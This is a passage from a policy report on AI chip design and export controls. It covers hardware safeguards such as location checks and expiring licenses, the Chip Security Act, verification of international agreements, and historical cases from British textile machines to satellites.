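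Migration to the United States is larger. Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020) estimated in *The Chipmakers* that about 40% of highly skilled workers in the American chip industry came from abroad, most often from India and then China. If that share holds for design, about 24,000 of the 60,000 designers SIA counted in the United States are immigrants. The deemed-export rule doesn't affect the many who are citizens or permanent residents, but it makes new arrivals slower and more expensive to hire.

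Companies that can't bring an engineer to the United States often employ one elsewhere. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023), the economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, that they failed to get. Highly international companies hired about 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. Her study covers many industries, but chip companies with large centers in Bengaluru fit the highly international group well. Strict controls on foreign engineers in Austin would therefore probably speed up the spread of design work.

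Slow licensing also hurts partners. Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, describes BIS as under-resourced and busy with enforcement, and says routine technology licenses for India appear to take longer as a result. Companies also need licenses to bring in technology for demonstrations, and Indian companies reportedly wait longer for these than American companies do because of delays on the Indian side. Mittal recommends approving trusted companies once instead of licensing every transfer.

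She also reports a recurring American worry that India could become a "second China" by acquiring foreign technology and then competing with its suppliers. The worry makes more sense for manufacturing than for design, where American companies have already trained tens of thousands of Indian engineers. BIS could approve known design centers in advance and spend the time it saves on controlling manufacturing know-how.

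For engineers already in the United States, permanent residence would often work better than a deemed-export license. It removes the need for that license and gives them a reason to stay. It also makes them US persons, so to work in an advanced Chinese factory later, they would need a license or have to give up their residence.

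## Building safeguards into chips when many firms design them

Foundry checks and rules for engineers take effect before anyone sells a chip, but smuggling happens afterwards. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Some proposals would therefore build safeguards into the chip or its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it.

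Building safeguards into chips requires the designer's cooperation, and at least 26 companies have designed or announced AI chips for data centers. Most of these companies are American, so the US government can still regulate the designers of the chips that provide most new computing power outside China. That would change if companies elsewhere won a large share of the market.

### What each safeguard must do

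Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, on a scale from deployable today to speculative. The table covers the four that depend most on the chip's designer.

| Safeguard | What it must do | Who must build it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show roughly where the chip is | The designer; someone else runs the servers | Needs only engineering, if done in software |
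| Tamper-resistant identity | Prove which chip is answering | The designer, with the factory or packager | On sale, but not secure against a determined state |
| Workload reporting | Record what the chip computes, in a form its owner can't falsify | The designer | Needs research |
| Expiring license | Slow or stop the chip unless an authority renews its permission | The designer, with a licensing authority | Needs research and faces strong political objections |

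To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometers away. Even a radio link at the speed of light would allow only 600 kilometers, far less than the roughly 2,600 kilometers between Singapore and Shenzhen. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

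Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to rule out China but not to distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian data center hub across the strait. The checks also don't reveal who is renting the chip.

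A check on a chip's location fails if someone copies the chip's secret key, because a machine in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture and runs only firmware with a valid signature. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and the features don't stop an owner who attacks the chip physically.

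Workload reporting is harder. The H100 already counts its operations and memory traffic, but those counters exist for debugging, and firmware can access them. Its protected computing mode can verify work on a single chip, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

The most detailed design for an expiring license, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a newly signed license refills it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's total. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough if the blocks must also resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. An alternative design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside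 world. This is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only one device, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

### What Congress and companies had done by December 2026

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven colleagues introduced that May, focused on location and would have required chipmakers to include location verification in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves more invasive measures to a study.

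The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department even more choice. The department would have a year to decide whether to require location signals or accept periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by auditing at random times. The number of designers would also matter much less with audits, since an inspector can count chips from any designer.

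Congress was close to passing the act in early December. According to Faisal, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The same package includes two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

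SIA, the chip industry's trade group, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia, an SIA member, told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the measure, says prototypes already run on H100s.

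Nvidia's own products suggest that Foster is right, at least about rough location. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, and Voltgrid News reports that the software's signed identity reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations.

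Customers seem willing to accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it gets them chips. A reseller with a Malaysian office told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped with approvals (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly already tracks its own AI chips to prevent theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

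### Who designs AI chips

The table counts companies that have designed or announced accelerators for data centers. Smaller start-ups would make the list longer.

| Group | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American chip companies | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova, Tenstorrent, d-Matrix | 9 |
| American cloud and AI companies | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI | 5 |
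| Chinese companies | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame | 8 |
| Others | Graphcore (Britain), FuriosaAI and Rebellions (South Korea), Preferred Networks (Japan) | 4 |

The cloud companies rarely design their chips entirely by themselves. Broadcom has helped Google with its TPUs for about a decade and is also OpenAI's partner. Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip have worked on Amazon's chips. Such contractors turn a customer's architecture into a layout and often supply the circuits that connect the chip to memory and other chips. A government that wanted the same safeguard in all the cloud companies' chips could therefore start with a few contractors.

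Nvidia remains far ahead, but the 86% share that Akimitsu reports probably leaves out many of the chips that cloud companies make for themselves. If Google's chips provide 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's, as CFR calculated, Nvidia's share is at most 75% (100/134), and counting Amazon, AMD and Huawei would lower it further.

### How much a mandate on Nvidia would cover

Suppose the world makes 27 million H100-equivalents of computing power a year, roughly what Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output implies if Nvidia's share is 86%. Suppose also that ten companies of equal size make the rest.

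| Nvidia's share | Computing power outside a mandate on Nvidia alone (H100-equivalents) | Designers needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 3.8 million | 4 |
| 75% | 6.8 million | 7 |
| 50% | 13.5 million | 9 |

Even a mandate with 86% coverage leaves out enough computing power for 37 clusters of 100,000 H100s. A buyer with something to hide will look for chips without the safeguard. If that buyer needs only 1% of the world's output, raising coverage from 50% to 86% makes little difference as long as someone outside the mandate is willing to sell.

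Few such sellers currently have many chips to sell. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips in data centers they control, and foundries have little spare capacity for a newcomer that wants to serve customers trying to evade safeguards. The 14 American companies in the count are also all under US jurisdiction. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so a US law covering all American designers would probably apply to well over 90% of new computing power.

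An Indian or Korean company that won 20% of the market would reduce the coverage of chip safeguards far more than Nvidia hiring more engineers in Bengaluru would, because the United States would need another way to get safeguards into that company's chips.

### Reaching the other designers

The simplest way to cover many designers is to make the safeguard a condition of export. The House committee's text covers any controlled chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, whoever designed it. US export rules already apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so accelerators that TSMC makes for an Indian start-up could fall under the same requirement.

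An export condition doesn't cover chips that stay in the country. Google, for example, can design a TPU and install it in Iowa without exporting anything. This gap hardly matters for preventing smuggling, but a government that wanted to monitor American training runs would also need a domestic law.

A government could also require foundries to refuse to make accelerators that lack an approved safeguard. A foundry can recognize a circuit block if its layout is fixed and known in advance. It would struggle to tell whether the block controls the rest of the chip, because a designer could include it without connecting it to anything important. Someone would have to test finished chips, for example by letting a license expire and checking whether the chip slows down. Foundries and packagers are better placed to help identify chips, because they could load a key into each chip during manufacture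 or testing and enter the chip in a registry.

Compliance would be much easier for small designers if they could license a finished security block, as they do for memory interfaces. Ansari mentions two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, that could serve as a starting point. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra together, so some of the largest designers already accept the idea of a shared security block.

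A shared block also has a shared weakness. Suppose any safeguard has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If 26 companies each design their own, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 94%

and evasive buyers will seek out that company's chips. With one shared block the chance is only 10%, but a flaw would affect every chip at once. The shared block still looks like the better choice, since many more experts would examine it and a start-up is unlikely to have a strong security team of its own.

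Design software is the least promising place to enforce the requirement. A layout program could refuse to produce a final file unless the block is present, but the designer could remove the block afterwards with another program. The software would be more useful for helping honest designers check that they connected the block correctly.

None of these measures would reach a Chinese designer that uses a Chinese factory and sells at home. China would have to require the safeguards itself, presumably under an agreement.

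### Would rivals trust each other's safeguards?

China's reaction so far suggests that it would not trust an American safeguard. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. A year later Beijing denounced the three measures in the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

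China would fear that an American-designed safeguard contained a hidden way to spy on its data centers or shut them down, while the United States would fear that a Chinese-designed one could be secretly bypassed. Some proposals would require several governments to sign each license, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. Ansari rates this approach as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one government refuses to sign.

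An open design would help, since both sides could inspect it. They would still have to confirm that the factory had built what the design describes. Inspectors could take finished chips at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the published layout. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

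At about $31,000 per chip, the sample would cost around $9 million, which is affordable for a major agreement. Recognizing the alteration is harder, because a small change among 80 billion transistors is easy to miss.

Protection against physical attack doesn't have to be perfect. A state laboratory can probably open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible for anyone to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Seals that show tampering could be enough if inspectors check them regularly.

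The spread of design talent could even be useful here. Engineers in a country that both rivals trusted could design the security block, so neither rival would have to accept the other's work. India has the engineers, but China would probably object because many of them work for American companies.

### Verifying an agreement without built-in safeguards

International verification could begin before any of this hardware exists. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips. They would add on-chip mechanisms later to reduce the number of inspections and allow more uses of AI.

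Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure a data center's electricity use and network traffic from outside the chips. They could also rerun parts of a declared training run to check that the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the operator cut the power. Most of these methods work with any company's chips, although *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether they can cover every case without on-chip security features.

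More chip designs would make inspection harder. Inspectors would have to learn how much electricity each design normally uses and how its network behaves during training. Rerunning a calculation is also easiest on the kind of chip that first ran it, because different designs round numbers slightly differently. A verification body might therefore have to keep machines from a dozen companies, where a few Nvidia models would once have been enough.

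Inspectors also have to find the chips. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Built-in location checks could help with future chips, but inspectors would mostly have to find chips already in use through sales records, informants and searches.

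## What earlier attempts to contain technology show

The case for controlling chips through factories assumes that manufacturing is much harder to copy than design. Governments have acted on similar assumptions for three centuries, and six cases, from British textile machines to American satellites, partly test them. Designs and skills often spread before the ability to manufacture did. But Taiwan acquired a working chip factory in less than two years because an American company agreed to teach it how to make chips.

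### British artisans and textile machines

Britain passed its first law against recruiting artisans for work abroad in 1719, after the financier John Law took 200 to 300 people to France. From 1750 Parliament also banned exports of tools and machines, mainly for textiles. An artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison (Bensimon 2023, *Artisans Abroad*).

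About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800 anyway. One of them, John Holker, settled in Rouen in 1751, brought in workers from his native Lancashire and introduced the spinning jenny and the water frame, two of the most important spinning machines. Smugglers hid machinery in ordinary packages and sent it across the Channel on fishing boats. Owners could insure a shipment against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post.

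Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines. The reformer Joseph Hume thought Britain should instead export the machines and keep the workmen. Manchester's machine makers disagreed. By then, building a machine took several specialized trades, so one emigrant could no longer reproduce it. The government licensed machine exports case by case and refused only about 10% of 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843, when Parliament dropped the ban. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes that the whole policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce.

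Skills took longer to spread than machines. When the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud visited Wales in 1817, British iron technology was probably about 35 years ahead of French. From 1820 he brought over some fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, who refined iron in a furnace. He later told a government inquiry that his French workers wasted more fuel and iron than he saved on their wages. These workers had started at 22 to 25, and he expected their children to become as good as the British. By the mid-1840s his company was the fifth-largest iron producer in France.

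Britain stayed ahead long after the bans had failed. Its share of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States was 45% around 1830 and still 35% around 1880. Its lead evidently came more from experience and scale than from the bans.

### Soviet copies of American chips

The CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells how Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, told his engineers to copy it.

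From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985) accompanied a US government report on how the Soviet Union got around those controls. In about a decade, the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, and analysts could trace most Soviet chips to a Western original. Soviet engineers named their version of Intel's 8080A the KR580IK80A, keeping the end of Intel's part number.

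The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the Soviet Union four to six years behind in microprocessors. The gap in output was much larger. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would mean between 60,000 and 600,000. Low volume also slowed improvement, because engineers at a factory that makes few chips take longer to find out which production steps are ruining them.

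Soviet designers adapted their designs to what their factories could make. They often split a processor across several simpler chips where an American company would have used one, much as Huawei now uses smaller dies.

Even with a complete foreign factory, the Soviet Union struggled to produce computer memory. A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an early type, and handed it over in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. By then the Japanese company had stopped making this kind of memory itself.

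It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag export controls caused. The CIA put most of the blame on central planning, secrecy and production quotas, which would have slowed the industry even without the controls. The Soviet computer industry was already weak before the microprocessor existed. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States.

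The controls had some effect. By the Soviets' own accounting, they met only about a third of their requests for particular Western documents and equipment each year. But some of what they got was valuable, such as documents on the American F-18 fighter that saved them an estimated five years of work on radar. The US government published these figures to build support for better protection of Western technology, so it had reason to stress the Soviet successes.

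### Taiwan's licensed chip factory

In the early 1970s Taiwan's government decided to build a chip industry with American technology. The National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute* traces the plan to Y.S. Sun, who became economics minister, and Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Sun had founded a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which signed a license agreement with RCA on March 5, 1976. The next month ITRI sent 19 young engineers to RCA, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. The project had a four-year budget of $10 million.

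Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) explains that ITRI's advisers wanted it to master manufacturing rather than have a supplier hand over a factory ready to run. The engineers therefore trained for a year in chip design, manufacturing and quality control, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. Meanwhile, ITRI built its own plant at home. Robert Tsao, who later ran the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, recalled in a 2012 oral history for the Computer History Museum that the team's task was to learn the "entire technology".

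The plant opened in October 1977, about 19 months after ITRI had signed the license. Its 7.5-micron process was behind the best of the time, which probably made RCA more willing to license it. ITRI's engineers went on to staff UMC and then TSMC, which also got technology from the Dutch company Philips. TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing only in the late 2010s, about four decades after the plant opened.

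### Centrifuge designs and their parts

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a very fast rotor, so that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall. Many centrifuges linked together can make fuel for a power plant or material for a bomb. Centrifuges are now the main way to enrich uranium, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

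The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with secret centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan bought special steel, valves and electrical equipment from European companies, often before export rules covered them. Governments tightened the rules as they discovered the purchases. Even with the designs, supplier contacts and strong state support, Pakistan took until about the mid-1980s to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

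Libya later bought designs and parts from Khan's network but never got an enrichment plant running. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian workshop to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program. Libya lacked the engineers and workshops to make the parts itself, so a government that found the supplier could stop the program.

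Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that suppliers are a lasting chokepoint. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. Fourteen countries had done so "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp also found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the earlier programs, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

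Both views can be right. Suppliers were a chokepoint for countries that chose to buy centrifuges, which is quicker than developing them, while Kemp's evidence is about countries that built their own. His explanation is that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while most countries' industries have improved.

Urenco's roughly hundredfold improvement in its centrifuges made it a successful business, but it didn't make the old design any less dangerous. *Tracking the technology*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the company's partners went from machines that did at most 1 separative work unit (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year to machines that did almost 100. Producing the material for a bomb takes very roughly 5,000 SWU, so about 50 of the newest machines or 5,000 of the oldest could do it in a year.

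### Encryption software

In the 1990s US companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, usually of 40 bits. Every additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 computers. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computers

8 days × 2¹⁶ ≈ 524,000 days

or more than 1,400 years, so the limit made a real difference to anyone who relied on the export versions.

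Foreigners could get encryption software despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP reached other countries within days of its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as focused on where goods and data crossed borders, and as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. By 1999, an industry-funded survey had counted 805 competing encryption products from 35 other countries.

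The controls also had a legal weakness that controls on machines don't have. In May 1999 a federal appeals court sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had argued that restrictions on publishing his source code violated his freedom of speech. Schneier on Security's *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* covers this and two similar cases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government relaxed its restrictions. The government eased the rules for 56-bit products in 1998, announced in September 1999 that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and issued the final regulations in January 2000. The computer industry saw these regulations as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

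For several years, however, the controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products sold abroad. A determined user could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade encryption.

### American satellites

In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites back onto its list of controlled weapons, which is governed by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after two American manufacturers allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed, which might also have helped its missile program. The French company Alcatel soon began selling "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, which its customers could launch on Chinese rockets.

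The main evidence that the controls helped foreign rivals comes from the US government. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeats the agency's 2007 finding that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. It put lost foreign sales at $588 million a year. In the new survey, 223 organizations said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. The Space Review estimated total American losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, and reported that Alcatel's market share had doubled to over 20% between 1998 and 2004.

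*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) makes a strong case against this account. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, when the same controls were still in force. The earlier fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several satellite operators. Companies also record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, at least three years after the order. The high American share of 1996–1998 therefore came mostly from satellites ordered while ITAR had applied the first time. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite wasn't launched until April 2005, after most of the fall had happened, so sales of such satellites can hardly explain it.

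The ITAR-free label was also partly false, and designing out American components was harder than it suggested. US investigators found that the most successful ITAR-free model contained American parts that some suppliers had exported without the right licenses. The model's maker had abandoned the product line by 2013.

BIS's figures also come from an interested party, because the reform then under discussion would move most satellites from the State Department's control to BIS's, as it did in November 2014. BIS's loss estimates relied on companies' own reports. The controls probably did reduce American manufacturers' sales somewhat, especially to customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch. But if the controls had made a rival permanently stronger, that rival should have kept its gains, and the market figures suggest that it didn't.

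### The six cases compared

| Case | What governments controlled | How it spread | How long it took | What stayed scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1719–1843 | Artisans and textile machines | Emigration and smuggling | Years for a machine, decades for an industry | Experienced workers |
| Soviet chips, 1960s–1980s | Chips, designs and chipmaking machines | Copying, espionage and illegal purchases | Four to six years for a microprocessor | Reliable mass production |
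| Taiwan, from 1976 | Nothing, since RCA sold a license | Training at RCA | 19 months for a factory, four decades for the lead | The most advanced processes |
| Centrifuges, from 1975 | Secret designs, then parts | Khan's theft and purchases, and other countries' own work | About a decade in Pakistan | Precision parts, for countries that couldn't make them |
| Encryption, 1990s | Software | Copying, and foreign products | Days for a program | Strong encryption in ordinary products |
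| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Satellites and their parts | European companies designed out American parts | About three years to the first offer | Substitutes for some American parts |

The Soviet and Pakistani cases fit the idea that designs spread sooner than the capacity to manufacture them. Soviet engineers could copy a Western processor within a few years, but their factories made perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as many as Western factories did. Pakistan had centrifuge drawings in 1975 but took about ten more years to produce weapons-grade uranium.

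Taiwan is a clear counterexample. Design skills and manufacturing arrived there together because RCA's staff could show ITRI's engineers what wasn't in the drawings. The Soviet Union also had a willing seller for its memory plant in Yerevan, so that alone wasn't enough. But ITRI's engineers had a year of training, and Taiwan could buy good materials on the world market, while the Yerevan plant depended on Soviet metal.

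Kemp's centrifuge builders are a different kind of exception. They needed neither stolen drawings nor a teacher, because the machine was simple enough for an ordinary industrial country to work out. In eighteenth-century Britain, a single artisan often knew both how to design a machine and how to make it, so it makes little sense to ask which kind of knowledge left the country first. As machine building split into separate trades, different people came to hold the two kinds of knowledge, which is why the Manchester manufacturers worried less about emigrants.

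Encryption and satellites are weak evidence either way. Software needs no factory, and Europe could already build satellites in 1999.

Manufacturing seems to lag well behind design when it requires many different skills and suppliers at once, and when nobody with those skills is willing to teach them. Advanced chipmaking easily meets the first condition. Whether it continues to meet the second depends on the few companies that know how to make advanced chips, and on their governments.

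### Why failures are easier to remember

Critics of chip controls often list earlier controls that they say backfired. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* names night vision equipment, satellites, high-performance computers, encryption, semiconductors and the machines that make them. CEPA's *H200* lists drones, satellites and encryption. Both include satellites, although Hoffner had shown years earlier that the evidence for this example was weak.

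Such lists can mislead even if every example is correct. Suppose governments impose 20 controls and half of them work. If people remember 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, they will recall eight failures and two successes, and will think that controls fail four times out of five.

Failed controls are easier to remember than successful ones because they result in a foreign product and an industry that complains about lost sales, whereas a successful control prevents a factory from being built. Chinese jet engines are a less familiar example of technology spreading slowly. For many years, China built its own modern fighters but still depended on Russia for many of their engines, which are very hard to manufacture.

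Writers also pick precedents to support a policy. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) retells the encryption disputes of the 1990s as a warning against new restrictions. The American report on Soviet technology theft was used to argue for restrictions. The six cases here are not a random sample either, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Even a complete list would leave another difficulty, because governments tend to impose controls when a rival is already trying hard to catch up. If the rival then succeeds, it might have done so just as fast, or faster, without the controls.

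### What a delay is worth

A control can fail to contain a technology and still be worth having. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports chip controls, argues that even imperfect controls raise China's costs and give the United States time to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and put its own AI to use (FDD, 2025).

How much a delay is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. If performance doubles every T years, a follower who is D years behind has a chip that is slower by a factor of

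gap = 2^(D/T)

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's top data center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a two-year delay means chips that are 2.6 times slower, and a five-year delay means chips that are 11 times slower.

The same formula can convert a performance gap into years of delay. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening of US rules could shrink the gap between restricted and unrestricted buyers from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At a doubling time of 1.43 years, the delay would fall from about 6.5 years to 2.6. A change in US policy could therefore remove about four years of delay even if Chinese factories made no progress.

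Four years is a long time relative to the projects governments might use it for. Secure on-chip meters, for example, would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy widely, according to the estimate Ansari cites. A delay of 6.5 years might be long enough for that, but 2.6 years would not be.

These calculations apply when only the gap between competitors matters. That isn't true of centrifuges, because a country forty years behind can still use them to build a bomb. Some dangerous uses of AI may be similar. A delay would then only postpone the danger, which is useful if someone uses the time to prepare defenses.

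Delay also costs both sides money, often in different ways. The Soviet Union set aside about half a billion rubles a year to acquire Western equipment and documents. American satellite makers lost orders, though probably fewer than they claimed. A government should weigh such costs against the delay it can realistically expect, allowing for the risk that its successor will trade the controls away.

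### How today's chip factories differ

Modern controls look stronger when compared with Britain's. A smuggler could hide textile machinery in a fishing boat, but an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in some 40 freight containers and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it. Today's governments are also much better at finding out what crosses their borders. Many foreign companies now obey American export rules to avoid penalties, whereas Britain couldn't reliably identify offenders even at home.

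Encryption is a good precedent for chip designs and AI models, which people can copy as files, but a poor one for chips. A stolen chip layout is useless without a factory that can make the chip. The main lesson from the 1990s is that compute governance shouldn't depend on keeping design knowledge secret, and for the most part it doesn't.

Satellite buyers could turn to European suppliers from the start, whereas chip designers have no alternative source of extreme-ultraviolet lithography and few for high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Designers who want to avoid American rules can remove an American circuit block from a chip, but TSMC's factories also use American machines. The satellite case is more relevant to older manufacturing processes, which many factories offer. Strict rules on those processes could well send orders elsewhere.

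A basic centrifuge is much easier to build than an advanced chip factory. The design dates from the 1960s, a capable workshop can make one, and a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide. Chipmaking technology keeps advancing, and a factory for the best chips is far too large to hide. But the difference would shrink if older chips became good enough for dangerous AI, because the manufacturing technology needed would then also be fixed.

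The Soviet case is the closest in subject but probably the most misleading. The Soviet Union had a closed economy with little consumer electronics, so its chip factories never reached the production volumes that American and Japanese companies learned from. China has some of the world's largest electronics manufacturers and buys on world markets wherever controls allow it. Its chip output still lags far behind, but some of the reasons that held the Soviet Union back don't apply. CoCom's members also traded little with the Soviet bloc, while many of America's allies now earn a great deal in China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the two periods, concludes with good reason that effective controls are more difficult today.

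Repeating Taiwan's success would cost far more today. ITRI's $10 million is equivalent to less than $60 million now, whereas a leading factory costs tens of billions, and 19 engineers could no longer learn a whole advanced process in a year. But paying an established chipmaker for help still works, and it is the method that a country with many chip designers and good relations with the United States is most likely to use. Export controls aim mainly at theft, smuggling and sales to rivals. They protect much less against a friendly government that pays an established chipmaker to build a factory and train the staff, and later disagrees with Washington about who may buy the chips.

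## Whether design hubs will build their own factories and whose rules they will follow

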